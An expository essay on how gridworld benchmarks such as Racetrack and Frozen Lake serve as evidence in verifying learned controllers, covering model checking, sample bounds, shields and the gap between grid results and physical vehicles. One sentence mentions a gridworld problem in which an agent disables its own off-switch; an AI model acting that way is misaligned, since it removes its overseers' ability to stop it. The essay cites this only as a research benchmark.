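# Grid-based toy domains as evidence for the safety of physical controllers

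## Grid domains and what it means to verify a controller

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what the machine does next, such as how far a car's wheels turn, whether an aircraft climbs, or which way a robot drives. Engineers increasingly build controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn a numerical reward. The result is typically a neural network. Since no one wrote the network's rules, engineers can't check them by reading the code, and researchers look for other ways to establish that it behaves safely. These methods, which range from mathematical proof to statistics on simulated runs, are collectively called verification.

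Researchers often demonstrate these methods on gridworlds, which are boards of cells where an agent moves step by step towards a goal while avoiding hazards. In Racetrack, a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall, and in Frozen Lake, a walker must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Researchers are seldom interested in the games themselves. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) opens with robotics and autonomous driving, and its experiments use a gridworld, the game Pacman and a media-streaming problem. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes Racetrack as "an autonomous driving challenge". It may be reasonable to draw conclusions about real driving from a board game, but doing so requires an argument that depends on exactly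 what the experiment established.

### A robot on six cells

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) uses the example of a robot on a grid of three cells by two. Each cell is a state, meaning a complete description of the situation within the model. In each state the robot has a few possible actions. In state s1, for instance, it can go east or southeast. If it tries to go east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. Labels mark the goal and the hazard.

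This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. How the robot reached s1 does not affect what happens next. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. It could be a list of six entries for six cells, but for a learned controller it is usually a neural network. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so every event has a definite probability.

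Model checking computes that answer. The user states a property in a formal language, for example that the robot reaches the goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, or asks how likely it is to reach the goal without entering the hazard first. For the latter question a common algorithm, value iteration, gives the goal the value 1 and every other cell the value 0. It then keeps replacing the value of each cell, apart from the goal and the hazard, by the average value of the cells that might come next:

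V(s) ← Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where a is the action that the policy picks in s, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that it leads to s′. The values settle at the probability of getting from each cell to the goal safely. (To find the best policy instead of checking a given one, the algorithm takes the largest such sum over all available actions.) A smaller sum gives the flavour. A policy that always goes east in s1 has left that cell within two steps with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and no one has to run the robot to find this out.

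Large models have too many states for a computer to calculate a probability exactly, so statistical model checking estimates it from simulated runs. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) require a trustworthy estimate to give an interval that extends at most ε to either side of its midpoint and contains the true value with at least the stated confidence. Okamoto's 1959 bound guarantees this after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong interval. An error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence requires 18,445 runs, whatever the size of the model. An error of 0.001 requires about 1.8 million, which matters when estimating the probability of a rare crash. Budde and colleagues also found that many tools use textbook approximations for their intervals and so give wrong answers more often than their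 stated confidence allows.

So far the controller has received the robot's exact cell. Kwiatkowska and colleagues then make two of the cells, s3 and s5, produce the same sensor reading. The model is now a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the controller receives observations that may not reveal the state. A policy that always takes the same action on the shared reading, whether south or east, has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy with memory does better by going east twice, which raises the chance that the robot is in s5, before turning south. Such a policy relies on a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system may be in, given past actions and observations. When properties of a POMDP have no time limit, no algorithm can settle every case, and the available tools return upper and lower bounds.

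### Single decisions and whole runs

The properties above are all closed-loop, meaning they describe what happens over time when the controller steers the system. An open-loop property describes only the controller's output for given inputs.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates open-loop and closed-loop requirements with one robot, which has a laser range sensor and three actions: forward, left and right. The open-loop requirement is that the network never prefers "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor reading within a stated margin of noise. A verifier can check this from the network alone, without a model of how the robot moves. The closed-loop requirement is that the robot never reaches a collision from any permitted starting point, however long it drives. To check this, the verifier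 also needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action.

A network can pass the open-loop check everywhere and still fail the closed-loop one, because small errors add up over a long run. Open-loop and closed-loop measurements can also rank networks differently. Weiss (2020), in *DeepRacing*, trained networks to drive a simulated Formula One car and found that a smaller error in the predicted steering and throttle commands did not necessarily come with better driving.

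Mazouni and colleagues note that most work on verifying neural networks covers only single calls to the network. Gridworlds have an advantage here because the entire world fits into the model, so researchers can ask the closed-loop question and often answer it exactly.

### What the board leaves out

Exact answers depend on simplifying the problem. Most grid domains have finitely many states, discrete time steps, known transition probabilities, and full observation of the state. Each of these simplifications replaces something that a physical controller has to handle.

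A car's position, heading and speed vary continuously. Two cars in the same grid cell may differ in a way that matters for safety, such as ten centimetres of clearance from a wall. A proof on a finite grid can still hold for continuous motion if the grid is a sound abstraction, meaning a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the detailed one. But a grid invented as a benchmark is not an abstraction of any particular vehicle, so a proof about it applies only to the grid itself.

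Time on a grid advances in whole steps, with one decision per step. A real controller reads its sensors at intervals while the vehicle keeps moving, and its commands take effect with a delay. The model omits whatever happens between steps. In a second example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two robots cross a row of three cells in opposite directions. The robots can crash when both try to enter the same cell. If they swap neighbouring cells, the model records no crash, although in a real corridor they would collide head-on. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say in a footnote that they assumed this for simplicity. The assumption is harmless in a textbook illustration, but a proof of collision avoidance on the same model would not rule out these head-on collisions.

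The transition probabilities represent the effects of friction, wind, worn parts and other people's behaviour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that the usual assumption of known probabilities is "seldom met in practice". If the robot's floor is slicker than the modeller thought and the true chance of moving east is 0.5, the probability of leaving s1 within two steps is 0.75. Exact arithmetic on the model will still give 0.84, and a million simulated runs of it will give about 0.84 too.

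Their remedy is to estimate a range for each probability and guard against the worst value in that range. They tested it on shields, components that block actions a model rates as too risky. With small to moderate amounts of data, shields that relied on single best estimates often missed the required level of safety, while the cautious shields met it. This is a real improvement on assuming the probabilities. However, the data came from a simulator, where they could try every action in every state up to 20,000 times, which no one can do with a car. The guarantee also covers the process that produced the samples, which here was the simulator.

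In most grid domains the policy receives its exact cell, whereas a physical controller gets camera images, range readings or an estimate of its position. A POMDP can model some of this sensing, but only if the modeller can specify which observations each state produces. That list is short for a grid of six cells, but nobody has such a list for a camera in changing light.

Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that methods with guarantees assume accurate models or known dynamics, or else do not scale, and that in open-ended settings "such assumptions collapse".

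That is too pessimistic about discrete models in general, since some already run on machines. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe mobile robots in offices and care homes whose control software repeatedly runs model checking on MDPs as the map of the building changes. They also describe underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks; in a real-world trial, policies from a model checker outperformed the existing hand-designed ones. But these are decisions about tasks and routes, such as which room to visit next, and they are discrete to begin with, unlike the decision of how hard to brake. The underwater trial is also evidence of good performance, but it doesn't bound the probability of an accident.

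### Three conclusions from one experiment

When a verification method succeeds on a grid, a reader may conclude that the algorithm is correct on its model, that it scales, or that the controllers it approves are safe in the world. These conclusions need very different support, but readers can easily move from one to the next.

A small grid is good evidence of whether a method is correct on the model, possibly the best available, because results can be compared with exact values. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) claim only that a shield enforces safety "within the assumed model". They use a tiny MDP to prove that no shield can both keep the probability of harm below a chosen limit and leave every safe policy unrestricted. Their grids also expose a weakness in an earlier type of shield, and such a failure counts against a method in any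 application. On a drone-delivery grid with a limit of 0.2, one variant of that shield blocked nothing, and an agent trained without regard to safety reached a bad state with probability 0.24, the same as with no shield. The shields that Heck and colleagues had proved safe stayed within the limit.

Heck and colleagues test scaling separately, on models from 15 states to about 87,000, and even their slowest shield handled about 700 queries a second. This is reasonable evidence that shields scale to larger boards, but physical systems mostly grow by adding variables. Six variables, such as two coordinates, heading, speed, steering angle and rate of turn, produce 10¹² states even at a coarse hundred values each. Model checkers have handled very large models, including versions of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states, but they can exploit regularities in protocols that vehicle dynamics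 may lack.

Safety in the world requires transfer, meaning that a conclusion reached on one model also holds on a more realistic model or on the physical system. A correct or fast algorithm does not provide this. The appendix to *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a five-state example. In simulation, the shortest path to the goal runs through a state from which the real version cannot recover. A flawless optimiser therefore finds the policy that is best in simulation, and that policy fails completely on deployment. Arguing for transfer requires evidence about how the model relates to the machine, which a larger grid does not supply. The cases from Racetrack to a small physical racing car differ mainly in how much of this evidence they contain.

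### Current practice

In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues write that shielding-type methods have been demonstrated "primarily in small-scale, discrete RL domains". They cite only one paper for this, from 2022, which is thin support in a fast-moving field, but the shielding papers of 2026 mostly support the claim. Three of the four test models in Heck and colleagues are grids, the smallest of which is five cells by three. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MiniGrid, a family of grid environments, where one task is to reach a goal along a slippery cliff without sliding into lava. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Frozen Lake grid, but also a highway simulator and an aircraft-taxiing problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses grids to state safety problems, such as an agent that disables its own off-switch,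 rather than to verify controllers.

The survey also reports that multi-step (closed-loop) verification has no standard benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. Their own comparison of tools therefore tests open-loop robustness to sensor noise, on networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. Only three of the methods in their overview table are multi-step, and most methods in the field assume dynamics that are known or closely approximated.

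Anyone with a new closed-loop method therefore has to choose a test environment, and a grid is free, fast and gives exact answers. A more realistic simulator is sometimes unavailable. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers could not train any agents for the aircraft-taxiing problem because Boeing's simulator is closed-source.

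## Racetrack: estimating how often a neural driver crashes

Racetrack started as a pencil-and-paper game. Players draw a track on squared paper and take turns moving their cars between grid points. Each move can differ from the car's previous move by at most one square horizontally and one vertically, so a player who enters a bend too fast cannot slow down in time. Martin Gardner published the rules in *Scientific American* in January 1973 and called the game "a truly remarkable simulation of automobile racing".

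In 1995 Barto, Bradtke and Singh made Racetrack a test problem for planning algorithms, with a single car and a chance that the driver's action has no effect. In 2020 researchers at Saarland University in Germany used three track shapes from that work to test a way of measuring how safely a neural network drives.

Klauck (2022) sets out the rules of this version in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*. The car has a position (x, y) and a velocity (dx, dy), all whole numbers, with velocity in cells per step. At each step the driver chooses one of nine accelerations (ax, ay), where ax and ay are each −1, 0 or 1. The new velocity is (dx + ax, dy + ay), and the car moves by that amount. For example, a car at (10, 5) with velocity (2, 0) that accelerates by (1, 1) lands on (13, 6). The acceleration fails with a fixed probability, 0.2 in most of the experiments,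 to represent a slippery road. When it fails, the velocity doesn't change, so the car in the example lands on (12, 5). The car crashes if it leaves the grid or if its path crosses a wall.

Unlike most gridworlds, Racetrack models momentum. A car moving at five cells per step needs five steps and ten cells to stop (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0), and a single failed attempt to brake at that speed adds another five cells. A bad decision can therefore make a crash unavoidable several steps before it happens.

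### From one run to a probability

The driver in the experiments is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration. Klauck describes its input as 15 numbers: position, velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of where the goal lies. In training, the network earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for a crash, and points counted for less the later they came.

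Klauck chose these numbers because they made learning work. With larger penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly. The penalty therefore doesn't measure how bad a crash is. How often a network crashes can't be determined from its training score and has to be measured separately.

Deep statistical model checking does this by letting the network drive in the model. With the network as its policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. The tool then works as follows:

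1. It places the car on a cell with velocity zero.
2. It passes the state to the network, which returns one of the nine accelerations.
3. It draws a random number to settle whether the acceleration takes effect, moves the car and checks for a collision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 moves, and records how the run ended.

After many runs from the same cell, the share that ended in a crash estimates the crash probability from there. The method doesn't use the network's internals, so it works equally well for a larger network or a program that a person wrote. The researchers repeated this for every free cell and coloured the track by the result to make a heat map of where the network is dangerous.

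### How many runs are enough

The researchers asked for an error below ε = 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). Okamoto's bound then gives ln 40 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4, which rounds up to the 18,445 runs mentioned earlier.

This is a worst-case number. Far fewer runs are enough when nearly all of them end the same way. By the usual normal approximation, a crash probability of 0.5 requires about 9,600 runs, while a probability of 0.01 requires only about 380. In the experiments the number of runs varied from cell to cell, so the tool evidently used a method that adapts to the outcomes rather than Okamoto's fixed number. As a result, half-trained networks took the longest to assess, while barely trained networks, which nearly always crashed, and well-trained ones, which nearly always arrived, were quick.

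The 95 per cent confidence applies to each cell separately. The larger of the two Barto tracks has about 550 free cells, so as many as 27 of its intervals could be expected to miss the true value. Dividing δ by 550 gives 95 per cent confidence in the whole map at once and raises Okamoto's number to about 50,000 runs per cell. That is less than three times as many runs, and it is worth doing to certify a whole track rather than a single starting point.

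An error of 0.01 is also large for a safety figure, because an estimate of zero with that error is compatible with one crash in a hundred trips. If all 18,445 runs end safely, a sharper calculation puts the crash probability below about 1 in 6,000 with 95 per cent confidence. A crash rate near that limit would still be alarming for a vehicle that makes several trips a day.

### Where the networks fail

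The researchers tested the network with the highest training score on each track. On the smallest track, the crash probability was below 0.1 starting from most cells. On the other two tracks, one a larger track with several bends and the other a ring, it was above 0.5 over large areas. Risk generally grew with distance from the goal, though the smallest track also had a patch of higher risk in the left turn before the finish.

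A high crash probability may be due to the network's decisions or to the road conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a stress test on the larger Barto track. They raised the chance of a failed acceleration from 20 per cent, the level in training, to 50 per cent, and measured the network's probability of reaching the goal without a crash. They also applied ordinary model checking to the MDP without the network, which gives the highest probability that any driver could achieve. Even the best driver would sometimes fail under these conditions. But much of the failure was due to the network, which came close to the best possible probability only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere.

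This comparison is hard to make outside a small model because nobody knows how well the best possible driver would do on a real road. A tester who sees a car slide off therefore can't tell how much better another controller would have done.

The experiments also exposed a fault in the usual practice of choosing the network with the highest average training score. On the same track, the score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes and peaked at 90,000, so an engineer who relied on it would have deployed the later network. The heat maps showed that this network's overall chance of reaching the goal had gone up, but that the chance had dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start.

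On the ring, the researchers compared networks trained only from the starting line with networks trained from random points across the track. Those that always began on the line happened to find their first route to the goal along the bottom, kept to it, and never learned to drive the top half. The training curve did not show this. Perspicuous Computing, the research centre behind this work, reports on its project page *Deep Statistical Model Checking* that researchers have since built the measurement into training. They pause at intervals, find the regions where the network does badly, and concentrate further training there.

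To check whether neural drivers are harder to assess than hand-written ones, the researchers also assessed a simple program that brakes when a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It reached the goal somewhat less often than the best networks did. It also needed more runs to assess, because it drove more riskily and its results varied more. Calling the network took only a few milliseconds, so the neural drivers were no harder to assess.

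To test larger maps, the researchers divided each cell of the larger Barto track into N × N smaller ones, for N up to 5, and trained five networks at each size. The model grew from millions of states to almost 150 million. The number of runs per starting cell barely rose, but the runs became longer, so the time per starting cell grew in proportion to the map. The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on one processor, though the work is easy to split across many machines.

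This is good evidence that the computation needed depends on the length of a run and not on the number of states. But the researchers measured only starts from standstill, of which the largest map has about 14,000, rather than all 150 million situations. Runs from these starts pass through other states, but the sample may miss rare combinations of position and speed.

### The case for a simple benchmark

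In *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions*, Baier, Christakis and colleagues defend Racetrack as a research testbed, though they concede that it is "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving". They argue that it gives researchers a common, precise model for comparing methods, that it scales easily and anyone can download it, and that researchers can make it more realistic one feature at a time.

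They divide automated driving into perception, predicting what others will do, and choosing a manoeuvre, and use Racetrack to study only the last. Klauck lists the simplifications in the basic version. There is one car and no moving traffic. The car receives the full scene instead of using sensors, and it doesn't have to obey traffic rules or save fuel. The weather and road surface never change, and the grid is coarse.

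Klauck also argues that the absence of sensors is less drastic than it sounds, because systems for real cars often have a perception stage that reduces camera images to a list of relevant objects, and Racetrack starts from such a list. Many driving systems are built this way, but in Racetrack the list is always correct. A network that drives well when it knows its exact cell may drive badly when its estimate is off by one cell. The crash probabilities measured in Racetrack therefore apply at best to a car with perfect perception.

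The defence is more convincing when a toy domain reveals a fault than when it gives a favourable result. The drop between 70,000 and 90,000 episodes proves that a standard training method can produce a network whose blind spot worsens as its score rises. One example is enough to prove this, even if it doesn't look like a road, so engineers who train real controllers in the same way have reason to look for the same fault. But if a network had a crash probability of at most 0.001 from every cell of the ring, that would be no reason to expect a low crash rate on a real road, which depends on every item in Klauck's list.

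Baier and colleagues propose to remove the simplifications in stages. They would first add fuel consumption, changing road and weather conditions, and moving traffic, then refine the grid, and later introduce continuous motion, the driver's own viewpoint and incomplete information. By 2020 they had added tarmac, sand and ice surfaces and different engines and fuel tanks, and they were developing a motorway version in which the car sees only its surroundings. Most of these changes add detail to a model that is still a finite grid. The step to continuous motion is harder because of how the existing model checks for collisions and what happens when its cells become smaller.

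### When a car jumps over a wall

A car in Racetrack moves several cells in one step, so the model has to compute which cells the car passed through. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues explain in *Details of the Racetrack Jani Model* that older versions checked one point along the path for each cell the car moved in the x direction. They call this "problematic" when the car moves further in the y direction.

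When the car moves one cell across and four up, from (0, 0) to (1, 4), the older rule checks only one point after the start, the end point. The car could jump over a wall three cells thick, and the model would record the move as safe.

Gros and colleagues therefore use the larger of the two distances, here four. The points on the line are (0.25, 1), (0.5, 2), (0.75, 3) and (1, 4), and the model rounds each to the nearest cell. The first becomes (0, 1) and the third (1, 3). The second lies exactly on the border between cells (0, 2) and (1, 2), so rounding assigns it to only one of them, although the true line runs through both, with an eighth of its length in each. If the wall is in the cell that rounding leaves out, the car clips its corner and the model records no crash.

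The newer rule is much better than the old one, and its remaining error hardly matters when comparing networks on the same board, but it does matter for any claim about motion in continuous space. More runs cannot correct the error because every run uses the same check. A safe check would count every cell the line touches, just as the work on the bouncing ball applies worst-case treatment to a whole grid. Even this check would treat the car as a point without width.

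### A finer grid is a different road

In the scaling study, the cells became smaller but the rules stayed the same: the car could still change its speed by one cell per step, and each acceleration still failed with a fixed probability. A finer grid, which is on Baier and colleagues' list, may therefore not remove the error as one might expect. The following calculation of what this means physically is an original derivation from the rules, not a result from the Racetrack papers.

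Let a cell be h metres wide and let a step last τ seconds. The strongest acceleration changes the velocity by one cell per step within one step, which is h/τ² in physical units. If the cells become N times narrower, each is h/N wide. For the car to keep the same maximum acceleration, the new step length τ′ has to satisfy

(h/N) / τ′² = h/τ², and so τ′ = τ/√N.

With cells a quarter as wide, each step lasts half as long. A period that used to contain m steps now contains m√N.

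Suppose that the driver brakes throughout this period, and that each attempt works with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Each success now removes a smaller amount of speed, (h/τ)/√N. The average loss of speed is 0.8 · m · h/τ, whatever N is. The standard deviation, which measures how much the loss varies from one run to the next, is

0.4 · √m · (h/τ) / N^(1/4),

and this shrinks as the grid becomes finer. At N = 5, the finest grid in the study, it is a third smaller than on the original track.

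The effect on bad luck is stronger. On the original grid, the brakes do nothing for a whole step with probability 0.2. At N = 4, two shorter steps fill the same time, and the brakes fail on both with probability 0.2² = 0.04. At N = 16, there are four steps, and the brakes fail on all of them with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. On a very fine grid, the randomness almost disappears, leaving a predictable road and a car with 80 per cent of its braking power.

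One could instead keep the duration of each time step fixed. The same rules would then give the car only 1/N of its original acceleration, so at N = 5 it would brake a fifth as hard. Either way, the crash probabilities on the refined and original tracks apply to different physical situations.

This does not affect the findings about computing time, which concern only the size of the model. But refinement alone does not make Racetrack more like a real slippery road. On ice, a loss of grip lasts for some time or distance, however finely a modeller divides it. To reproduce this, the model would have to track from one step to the next whether the car is sliding, and someone would have to measure how long real slides last.

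### Proof in place of estimates

Statistical estimates always leave some chance of error. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues instead set out to prove that the car cannot crash within 50 steps (*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, 2021). They used 26 variants of Racetrack, which differed in the track, the quality of the network, the kind of noise and the safeguards around the network.

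Christakis and colleagues analysed a program of about 400 lines of C that calls a neural network and moves the car. They used abstract interpretation, which follows sets of states through the program instead of one state at a time. These sets may include states that can never occur, but they include every state that can, so the abstraction is sound. One analyser works out which inputs can reach the network and passes them to a second analyser, which bounds the network's possible outputs and passes the bounds back. This exchange is essential, because when they left the network out and allowed for any output, they could not prove safety from any starting cell.

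They proved that, with well-trained networks and one form of noise, the car always reaches the goal from 216 of about 230 possible starting cells on the small track, from 455 of about 550 on the larger one, and from 499 on the ring. The analysis took between 8 and 19 minutes per cell on average. A cell without a proof is not necessarily dangerous, since the analysis may have been too coarse.

In this study, an acceleration can fail at any step, with no probability assigned to these slips, and the proof has to cover every combination of them. That is a stronger requirement than an average over random slips. But Christakis and colleagues switched the slips off near walls, which in the results above meant within three cells of one. They report that fewer cells passed when they reduced this distance, and they did not try allowing slips everywhere because then no starting cell would have been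 provably safe.

A slip is most dangerous next to a wall, so the exemption removes much of the difficulty. Long stretches of the ring are lanes five cells wide between two walls, where every cell is within three cells of a wall. At this setting the car never slips there, so the proofs for those stretches cover only driving without slips. Christakis and colleagues write that the noise is meant to make verification harder, not to represent realistic conditions.

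They also tested uncertainty in the network's choice by making the analysis allow for every acceleration whose rating might exceed 0.25, not just the top-rated one. This modest uncertainty eliminated most of the proofs on the two larger tracks. The number of proved cells fell from 216 to 170 on the small track, from 455 to 109 on the larger one and from 499 to 195 on the ring. A second network analyser proved slightly more, at 181, 131 and 203 cells respectively.

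Worse networks also led to fewer proofs. On the larger track, however, a poorly trained network had more cells than a moderately trained one from which it was guaranteed not to crash but not guaranteed to reach the goal. Christakis and colleagues suspect that networks learn to avoid crashes before they learn to reach the goal. Adding a safeguard that simulated the next few moves and reversed the acceleration if the simulation predicted a crash allowed proofs for some additional cells. Simulating three moves ahead also raised the average time per cell from 28 minutes to an hour and 47 minutes.

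These proofs cover the software in more detail than the statistical estimates do, because they concern the C program itself. But they don't provide better evidence about a physical vehicle, because the program simulates the car's movement with the same whole-number positions and jumps, and the proofs don't check this simulation against a real car.

### Simulators without a formal model

The original tool needed a formal model of the environment, written in a modelling language that few machine learning researchers use. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement. It works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a widely used standard with one command to start a run and another to advance it by a step. Because the tool only counts the outcomes of runs, it can be used whether the simulator contains a grid or continuous physics.

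Gros and colleagues tried it on eight environments, including four with simulated bodies in continuous motion, such as a running two-legged cheetah and a walking humanoid. The humanoid took about 12 minutes to assess and a four-legged robot about 33. These simulators have infinitely many states, so the claim that computing time depends on the runs and not on the number of states holds beyond grids.

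There is also evidence for the warning about training scores. Gros and colleagues paused training after every update to measure the networks properly on Racetrack, a MiniGrid task and the cheetah. The training curve mostly lay outside the confidence interval of the true performance. On Racetrack and MiniGrid, the network with the best training score was also substantially worse than the best network produced during training. They attribute the difference between training scores and true performance to random exploration during training, small samples, and the fact that the network keeps changing while its score accumulates. They add that the two sometimes agreed, but that nobody can tell when they do without measuring.

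One of the eight environments is a successor to Racetrack with randomly generated tracks, a limited view and optional traffic. The network reached the goal in 84 per cent of runs, hit a wall in 8 per cent and failed in some other way in about 8 per cent, so counting only wall crashes would have missed about half of the failures. In a grid task with moving obstacles, the agent never hit anything but reached the goal only 49 per cent of the time. It often stood still until time ran out, so a controller can have a low collision rate and still be useless.

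That last result also shows a risk in the tool's default settings. The tool reported an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 for the probability of a collision and treated that estimate as final after 1,000 runs. The default formula calculates the interval's width from the variation in the sample, so a sample with no collisions gives a width of zero. After 1,000 runs without a collision, the true probability could still be almost 0.4 per cent. PyDSMC also offers methods that avoid this error, and Gros and colleagues recommend them for safety-critical uses, but the user has to switch them on.

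Without a formal model, researchers also can't compute how well the best possible driver would do, which is the comparison that made the stress test so informative. The estimate also still describes only the simulator. In principle, researchers could count crashes the same way on a physical machine, such as the small F1/10 racing car. But at one minute per run, Okamoto's 18,445 runs would take almost 13 days of continuous driving from a single starting position, and every crash would involve a physical car.

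## Frozen Lake and MiniGrid: blocking unsafe actions

A shield blocks risky actions just before the controller carries them out. It is supposed to reduce crashes, which measuring a neural driver's crash rate on Racetrack does not do. Researchers often test shields on Frozen Lake because its model is small enough to solve by hand, which makes it easy to see what the risk ratings of actions depend on.

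### The rules

Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documents the standard version, which comes with Gymnasium. A walker starts in the top left corner of a four-by-four or eight-by-eight grid and has to reach the bottom right corner without stepping into a hole. The controller receives the walker's exact cell as a number and picks one of four directions. Because the ice is slippery, the walker moves in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third. A move off the edge leaves it where it was. The run ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves on the small map and 200 on the large one.

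By default, only reaching the goal earns a reward. Falling through the ice is penalized no more than running out of time, so training does not steer a controller toward running out of time, even though that failure is harmless.

Users can change the probability that the agent slips. If they set the chance of moving as intended to three quarters, each perpendicular direction gets one eighth. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent slips with probability 0.05, compared with two thirds in the standard environment. Two papers that report Frozen Lake results may therefore use very different slip probabilities.

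### How to compute a shield

Suppose the walker stands beside a single hole. If it steers directly away, it can only move away or sideways, so the immediate risk of falling in is zero. If it steers sideways, one of the two perpendicular slips takes it into the hole, so the risk is one third. The risk is also one third if it steers straight at the hole.

The immediate risk is not enough, because a move can be harmless in itself and still lead to a cell with no safe way out. A shield therefore needs r(s), the lowest probability of ever falling into a hole that any controller could achieve from cell s. This is 1 in a hole and 0 at the goal. For all other cells,

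risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · r(s′), summed over all next cells s′, and

r(s) = the smallest risk(s, a) among the available actions a.

Value iteration solves these equations, this time starting from 1 in the holes and 0 everywhere else. The shield then permits action a in cell s if risk(s, a) is at most a threshold δ. In cells where no action qualifies, most shields permit only the least risky one. Some versions only count falls within the next h moves, and the right-hand side of their equations uses the values for h − 1 moves.

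The table gives r(s) for the small standard map. These values are an original calculation from the rules, not a published result.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1/28 | hole | 11/28 | hole |
| Row 3 | 2/28 | 3/28 | 5/28 | hole |
| Row 4 | hole | 2/28 | 1/28 | 0 (goal) |

The top row carries no risk because a walker that always steers up, against the edge, only slides sideways. The worst cell lies between two holes in row 2, where even the best action has a one-third chance of landing in a hole on the next step.

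Take the cell just below the start, which has a hole on its right. Steering left has a risk of 0.04. The risk is 0.35 for up, 0.36 for right and 0.37 for down, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 permits only left. (Walking down past the hole is slightly riskier than walking straight at it, since the cells below are worse.)

Computing a shield is fast. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it took 0.15 seconds on average for random 5×5 lakes and 15.4 seconds for 50×50 lakes.

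### Ice that slips backwards

Now suppose that the real ice also lets the walker slip backwards, with probability 0.01. In the top right corner there is an edge in front of a walker that steers up, and a hole behind it. The model rates this action as riskless. But the probability of falling in during 100 such moves is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A stricter threshold would not have helped, because an action with a calculated risk of zero passes even at δ = 0. According to the model, staying in the top row forever is the safest possible behaviour, but a controller that does this on the real ice will eventually fall into a hole.

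The model here omits a transition. Errors in the probabilities of known transitions also matter, particularly for actions near the threshold. In one example from *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield blocks a move north because the paths from that move into a hole have a combined probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. If the ice were slightly less slippery, the shield might allow the same move.

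### Risk per step and risk in total

Even with a correct model, a risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. The score risk(s, a) assumes that the walker behaves as safely as possible after action a. But the score is recalculated at the next step, and the walker may then take another permitted risk.

The small map has a drastic example, also an original calculation. Set the threshold at 0.2 and consider a controller that steers as follows:

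- Row 1: left in the first cell, up in the others
- Row 2: left
- Row 3: up, down and left in columns 1, 2 and 3
- Row 4: right in column 2, left in column 3

Every one of these actions has a risk below 0.18, except in the cell between the two holes, where nothing qualifies and left is among the least risky choices. The shield therefore never intervenes. But the controller steers away from the goal when it is right next to it, and can't slip into it either. It wanders around the lake until it falls, which happens with probability 1 and takes about 140 moves on average. (Gymnasium's limit of 100 moves would cut many of these runs short.)

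If the same controller steers down instead of left in that last cell, it reaches the goal 82 per cent of the time and falls the other 18 per cent. No controller reaches the goal more often. The shield blocks none of the actions either controller takes.

Heck and colleagues prove that such per-step shields give no overall guarantee, and design shields that limit the total risk of a run instead. Adding up the risks taken so far is not enough to do this. In their five-state example, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and in each state one action leads to certain harm. If the limit is 0.5, the agent may take the harmful action in one of the two states but not in both. A shield observes only the actual run, so when the agent proposes the harmful action in one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. It therefore has to fix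 in advance which state to allow the harmful action in, and will block some agents that were within the limit.

A pessimistic shield is based on the worst case for everything the agent might have done elsewhere. This made it so restrictive in the experiments that it permitted no more actions than a classical shield, which allows only those with the lowest achievable risk. Heck and colleagues got better results by starting from the classical shield and adding actions from logs of earlier runs, one at a time, as long as the total risk stayed within the limit.

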